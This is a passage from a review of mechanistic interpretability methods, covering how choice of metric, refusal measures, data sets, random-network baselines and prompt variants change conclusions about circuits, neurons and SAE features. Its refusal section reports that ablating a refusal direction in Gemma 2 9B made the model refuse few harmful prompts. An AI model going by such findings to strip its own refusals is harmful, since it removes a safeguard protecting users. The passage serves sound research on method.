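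The metric also affected where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located recall, with the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large as at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

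They recommend logit difference, partly because it excludes heads that raise the logit of every name equally. Even with a fixed metric, some choices remain, such as the order of averaging in a faithfulness score.

### Measures of refusal

Refusal is harder to measure because it is a property of a whole reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) uses two measures. One checks whether the reply contains any of 12 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". The other uses a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the reply as safe or unsafe. Researchers also use a score based on the first token alone, which compares the probability of words that often open a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry", with that of all other words.

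These measures can disagree about simple replies to a harmful request:

| Reply | Stock phrases | Harm rating | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't help with that." | No refusal | Safe | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry to hear that", then full instructions | Refusal | Unsafe | Refusal |
| "Sure", then vague and useless advice | No refusal | Probably safe | No refusal |

A harm rating is particularly unsuitable for testing whether a model refuses harmless requests, because a refusal and a helpful answer are both safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore uses stock phrases to identify these refusals. When its researchers instead used a harm-rating model on fine-tuned versions of Gemma, they usually found less over-refusal.

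Searching for stock phrases can miss refusals that are worded differently. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), human labellers judged 94 of 200 replies from 32 models (47%) to be refusals. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94, mostly because the wording was indirect. Including its few false alarms, the list would have put the refusal rate at 28.5%. A perturbation that only made a model refuse less directly could therefore appear to stop many refusals. Phrase matching did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), where it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

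*Steering to Say No* (2026) points out that the first-token score can show a small shift in a model's tendency to refuse, whereas a refusal rate changes only when a reply does. But the first token is not always informative. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it is going to refuse. The opening is an imperfect guide even in a model with more predictable refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that Llama 3.2 3B will open with "I can't", as it does in about 88% of its refusals, but this probability separates refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764.

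*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much the choice of response measure can change a conclusion. It studies refusals of questions a model cannot answer, rather than of harmful requests. Pushing the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B along a direction made 100% of its replies open like refusals, so by the first-token measure the direction controlled refusal completely. However, only about a third of the finished replies were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. When Kazei forced the model to start with the same opening without the push, about a third of the replies again became refusals. The push therefore seems to have controlled the opening and little else. In Gemma 2 2B, 30–40% of finished replies were refusals after a moderate push and 87% after a very large one.

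The first-token score can also influence which direction a researcher studies. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a common procedure that tests many candidate directions and keeps the one whose ablation lowers this score most. If a response's opening does not reliably indicate whether the model refuses, the procedure may select a direction that mainly affects openings.

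A judge that reads the whole reply avoids this problem but still needs a definition of refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the model states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does it. A silent change of subject does not count. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal, with or without such a statement. Two judges using this second definition agreed well (kappa = 0.88), which shows only that they applied it consistently.

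Different components can look the same when judged by refusal rate, even if the rate is measured accurately. Joad and colleagues derived 11 directions from different kinds of request, including requests that were harmful, incomplete or beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs of directions were far from identical, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, on both harmless and harmful prompts. The replies differed, with some citing a policy and others asking for missing information or deflecting the request.

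Refusal rates after ablation also differed between types of prompt. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety-related prompts in Gemma 2 9B, then tested the model on prompts it had previously refused. In one collection that covered hate speech, crime and similar subjects, the model now refused at most 6% of the prompts in any category. But it still refused 34–45% of prompts that were incomplete, had no definite answer or asked for something a language model cannot do. An experiment that used only harmful prompts would have suggested that a single direction accounts for nearly all refusal.

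### Labels that change with the data

Researchers also label components without intervening on them, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the model's final-layer vector, not an MLP hidden unit.

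The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between data sets. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these data sets could have given the neuron a clear label that failed on the other two. Across four data sets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

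Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron was more meaningful than any other direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Each data set also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the Quora sentences furthest along a direction can be unrelated to the Wikipedia sentences furthest along it. Some patterns may come from the annotators, who varied widely in how many patterns they found.

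Some directions do have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs in each data set, but for only 1.9% in all four. Random variation would produce such a trend about 1.7% of the time in one data set and almost never in all four, so most of the 1.9% are real trends. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test a label on several data sets.

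*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses this illusion by drawing examples from several kinds of text and studying neurons that promote a particular next word, so the label depends on a neuron's output as well as on what activates it. This makes the illusion less likely, though a neuron that is most active in only one kind of text could still produce it.

### Descriptions of random networks

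SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Researchers then score each description with a prediction test like the one Tigges and colleagues applied to neurons.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared SAEs trained on the ordinary models with SAEs trained on versions with random weights. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the two sets of scores overlapped. As a control, they replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

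Descriptions of features in random networks can be accurate. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active only on the word "river", and that description of it would be entirely correct. Heap and colleagues looked for such features by measuring the *entropy* of each feature's activity, or how widely it spreads over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

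Features from a trained network may not be meaningful either, because the SAE may contribute little beyond a large supply of directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. When each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, the average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

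Joshi and colleagues point out that a description can predict when a feature is active without establishing the feature's causal role. Even a causal test may not show that the description is correct. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues, the researcher changes some features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The constrained SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. The test learns which features to change, and with 73,728 to choose from, it may find a combination that works regardless of what each feature means.

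These constrained features are still partly learned, however. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score on the causal test fell to 0.57–0.62. When they instead fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.

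The appropriate baseline depends on the claim.

| Claim | Baseline to beat | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned this feature in training | The same method on a network with random weights | The feature reflects the text or the architecture |
| The SAE found the network's own features | An SAE with fixed random parts | Any large set of directions would do |
| This neuron stands for a concept | A random direction in the same activations | Similar inputs lie close together |
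| The description is precise | Texts that activate a similar feature but not this one | The description names only a broad topic |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the test in the last row and uses two language models to check each other's descriptions. For random networks, the scale of the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues got results closer to those of trained models with random weights that matched the trained weights' average and variance than with the models' original starting weights.

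Defenders of automatic descriptions reply that the scores track something real. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), checked whether high scores came only from testing descriptions on the texts that activated a feature most. Scores were much lower on randomly chosen texts, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. An early Anthropic study found that scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for the smallest random models.

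*Sparse Transformer* (2026) defends the scores by noting that they agree closely with human judgements. It reports an average score of 0.866 for neurons in a network designed to have few neurons active at once, and 0.667 for those in an ordinary network of the same width. Chance is 0.5. Agreement with people is a weak defence, since the BERT annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The gap between the two networks is better evidence, because both were trained and the same procedure gave them very different scores.

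Heap and colleagues, like Korznikov and colleagues, object to treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found real features. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features, and Korznikov and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues would accept a large lead over their constrained SAEs as stronger evidence that a new kind of SAE had learned real features.

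## Whether findings carry over to other prompts and models

Even when a circuit or feature beats every baseline, researchers have found it using particular prompts and a particular model. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads using 15 sentence templates and GPT-2 small, yet researchers usually speak of "the IOI circuit". This implies that an average over the prompts describes each of them, and that other wordings would have led to the same heads.

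### Variation from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. An edge that moves the logit difference by 0.2 on average might therefore move it by 0.1 on one prompt and 0.3 on another.

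Measuring every edge on every prompt takes too many runs for most purposes, so automated searches usually estimate the effects. The simplest method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), scores each edge by multiplying the change in its value by the gradient, as Arora and colleagues did for neurons. EAP scores varied even more than the exact effects, and their standard deviation often exceeded their average. Some of the variation is therefore real and some comes from the approximation.

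Researchers can still estimate an average despite variation on this scale. If the standard deviation equals the average, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 3% of the average. But a search then uses the averages and a cut-off to choose which edges to keep, so a small error can change the selection.

Méloux and colleagues resampled each data set 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was only 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

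Some of these circuits were also poor explanations. With the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits from seven versions of the search had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. We can learn little about how the model performs the task from differences between circuits that match it so poorly. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might fix, from the deeper problem that several explanations may fit even unlimited data.

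Better estimates do help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared EAP-IG, a widely used refinement of EAP, with their own method, CEAP. Both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is the edge's value after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient at that point, then

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

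Suppose an edge's value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The edge adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the metric, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives 10/9. It would therefore rank this edge above one that steadily adds a total of 1. When Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task, the CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

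The same study found a partly reassuring reason why circuits fit some prompts much worse than others. In one agreement template, the gap between circuit and model reached 20 times the model's own response, even though each prompt had its own circuit. The worst cases were prompts on which the full model hardly responded, as with the scores above 10,000% that Miller and colleagues reported. The absolute gap on such prompts tended to be small. This explains extreme scores better than it explains the spread of up to 50 percentage points among the middle half of Miller and colleagues' prompts.

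### Different templates for one task

Better scoring did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task and compared the circuits in pairs. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all across groups. Noise in the search can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the overlap within the groups as well. Circuits also varied with the template on IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

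Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word the task in endless ways. They add that an intervention designed on known templates may not work reliably on new ones. Méloux and colleagues found that their circuits overlapped by 0.80 on average when they paraphrased the prompts, much more than when they resampled them. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' argument, but the two averages cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. They also compared circuits for whole data sets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

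The grammar of the prompts suggests a less dramatic reading of the agreement result, in which a model might use different heads to find the right noun but then choose the verb form in the same way. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb agrees with the first noun, "senators". In "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes", it agrees with the second noun, "parent".

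Wu and colleagues swapped these two prompts' circuits, which share only 13% of their edges. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The senators circuit clearly failed to transfer to the teachers prompt, but their conclusion that it pushed the model in the wrong direction may be too strong. In this test, every edge outside the circuit carries values from the corrupted prompt "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the score at the corrupted prompt's level, which they do not report and which is probably negative too. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators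 prompt, despite the small overlap between the two circuits.

Wu and colleagues tested whether sparse networks use one circuit for all templates, in small coding models that other researchers had trained to have few nonzero weights. On choosing the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar loss. Making the models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the networks may have been reusing the same parts for everything.

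### Transfer between variants of a task

Testing a circuit on other prompts is more informative than counting shared edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this with 32 variants of four tasks in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. Some variants changed the wording, for example from "20 + 40 =" to "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" Others changed the number of names in an IOI sentence or replaced the names with letters. In the *entity binding* task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. Variants of this task included longer lists and questions about different positions in a list of eight.

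They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than that other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting a pair separately for each model.

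| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. That would happen if adding three numbers required everything that adding two requires and something more. In other cases, faithfulness fell sharply. Qwen's circuit for the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item and 0.27 on questions about the last one.

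If a researcher mixed the variants in one data set, the usual faithfulness test would not reveal such differences, and the researcher could mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and entity binding, in equal parts. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, at least as well as each task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

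Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts on which similar edges have large effects, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated unrelated tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, while random splits of the prompts showed a boundary in two. For the remaining 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. The method can suggest where a task divides, but a transfer test is still needed to confirm the division.

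### Rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a much smaller change to the prompts and reaches a different conclusion. In its main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated random words and the first five again, and should then repeat the target. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of the Pythia models, and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. In each of five models, they ran three circuit searches on each band and three on a mixture weighted by frequency, which gave 75 circuits.

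The circuits initially appear specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest band contained 3.2% of the network's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

The researchers then tested whether the edges that differ between bands have effects specific to their band. They started with the edges that all five conditions share, added those found in only one band, and measured accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the four larger models, the gain on other bands was 93–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The figure was 81% in the smallest model, but that model performs the task badly. Edges that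 looked specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. On a version of subject-verb agreement, the figures were 94–99%.

Another test copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. At the best layer, the models above 70 million parameters gave the answer from the first prompt at least 94% of the time, and changing the band made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears, because the best layer was usually close to the end of the network, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could pass the test if they encoded their answers in the same format.

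Word frequency did have one effect that was not a by-product of the search. The models' answers settled later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61–72%). The researchers could not explain the delay.

To check that their tests could detect specialisation if it existed, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not recall of memorised answers, and ablating the later MLPs did the reverse. When the researchers ran their usual search on these six models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit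 on the other.

### Noise, one mechanism or several

Two circuits for the same task can differ because the search is noisy, because the circuits describe one mechanism in more detail than the evidence supports, or because the model uses different mechanisms. Repeated searches and transfer tests together can usually distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Overlap between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt | Accuracy on the other kind of prompt |
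|---|---|---|
| Noise | No higher than between the two kinds | About as good |
| One mechanism, described too finely | Can be higher than between the two kinds | About as good |
| Different mechanisms | Clearly higher than between the two kinds | Much worse |

The word-frequency circuits fit a mixture of the first two rows. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits overlapped by an average of 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands, so repeating the search on the same kind of words produced circuits that differed almost as much as circuits for different kinds. The templates that Wu and colleagues compared clearly do not fit the first row, but choosing between the other two rows would require transfer tests on many more prompts than the pair they swapped.

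Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests, and their seven two-way failures fit the last row. They allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search, so a bad search could in principle cause a failure. But in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits from repeated searches worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. Noise in the search is therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27.

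Overlap alone would have been a misleading measure of transfer. The pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the average for word-frequency circuits in Pythia-1.4B, most of which transferred well. Among the task variants, median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

The studies also disagree about one-way transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes it to size, since a larger circuit can contain most of a smaller one. On subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. Size cannot explain the 86 one-way transfers between task variants, because Rai and colleagues kept circuits to the same share of edges. The overall conclusions conflict less, because a rare word in the same place in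 the same pattern calls for the same operation, whereas a longer list or a new sentence structure may not.

Transfer tests can mislead in both directions. A circuit that combines two mechanisms passes on both kinds of prompt, as the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding showed. A circuit can also fail because the search left out a part that matters only for the new prompts, even though the rest of the mechanism is the same.

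The ablations in the two-rule models provide a stronger test. If removing one set of parts from the full model harms performance only on the first kind of prompt, and removing another set harms it only on the second, the two kinds depend on different parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did not run this test for word frequency. It notes that its results can't show whether a model has one route that the search represents in several ways or several routes that can each produce the behavior. Ablating several circuits could help distinguish these possibilities.

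### From one model to another

The claim that head 9.6 is a Name Mover cannot apply to language models in general. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so even a copy of GPT-2 small trained from a different random starting point might have its Name Movers elsewhere. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways a finding might still carry over.

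| What the models share | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that do the same job |
| Timing | The heads form at about the same point in training |
| Position | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relations | The heads pass information to the same kind of later head |
| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

Two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, but the other kinds of match can strengthen the case. According to Trott, induction heads match in the first four ways. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to occupy similar relative positions, and depend on an earlier head that records the previous token. Trott suggests that they are common because tracking repeated tokens helps a model predict text, whereas a task that people define may not correspond to anything a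 model needs to learn.

To test timing and position, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. A head's score is the average share of attention it gives to the previous token, starting from the second token. For example, a head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of its attention at the second, third and fourth tokens of a four-token text scores 0.7. Trott computed these scores on ten English stories, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine random starting points, and Trott scored the heads at 16 stages of training.

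Strong previous-token heads appeared at a very consistent time in all four model sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to each model's highest score at each stage accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their highest scores rose faster and further. The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, it was layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the starting point, and different sizes shared little beyond some tendency towards the middle layers.

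Trott acknowledges that this is about the easiest case one could choose. The heads are simple, and all the models share a basic design and training data. The experiment also used few checkpoints after step 1,000, so it could have missed differences later in training. Its main limitation is that it measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them or patch their outputs. Two heads with the same attention pattern could add different things to the residual stream, so the results do not establish that the heads have the same function.

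*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an earlier study of more complicated behaviour, which followed the IOI circuit through training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The study found that the algorithm remained stable while the components carrying it out changed. This supports generalising about what the circuit does, but counts against generalising about which heads do it. Such claims are harder to extend to commercial models because developers seldom release versions trained from different starting points or saved at different stages of training.

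### The choice of test text

The choice of test texts matters even when the goal is to understand only one model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post of 14 November 2026, responds to Cammarata's claim that neurons are already clean and to the related experiments by Tigges and colleagues. The writer welcomes the experiments but asks what texts they used. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen yet, so an explanation should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The writer suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

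testingthewaters lists five kinds of text on which to repeat the tests:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- nonsense made of random words
- *glitch tokens*, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasised in later training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

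The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that neurons are harder to interpret on such texts, but other studies offer some evidence. The word-frequency study used random words, and its circuits for repeating them worked well, although repetition is a narrow task. In BERT, however, a label that fitted a neuron on one data set often failed on another, even though all the texts were ordinary English.

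An average over ordinary text could easily hide a failure on unusual text. Suppose neuron descriptions are 95% accurate on a large collection in which one passage in a thousand is a jailbreak. If the descriptions were wrong on every jailbreak, those errors would lower the overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.
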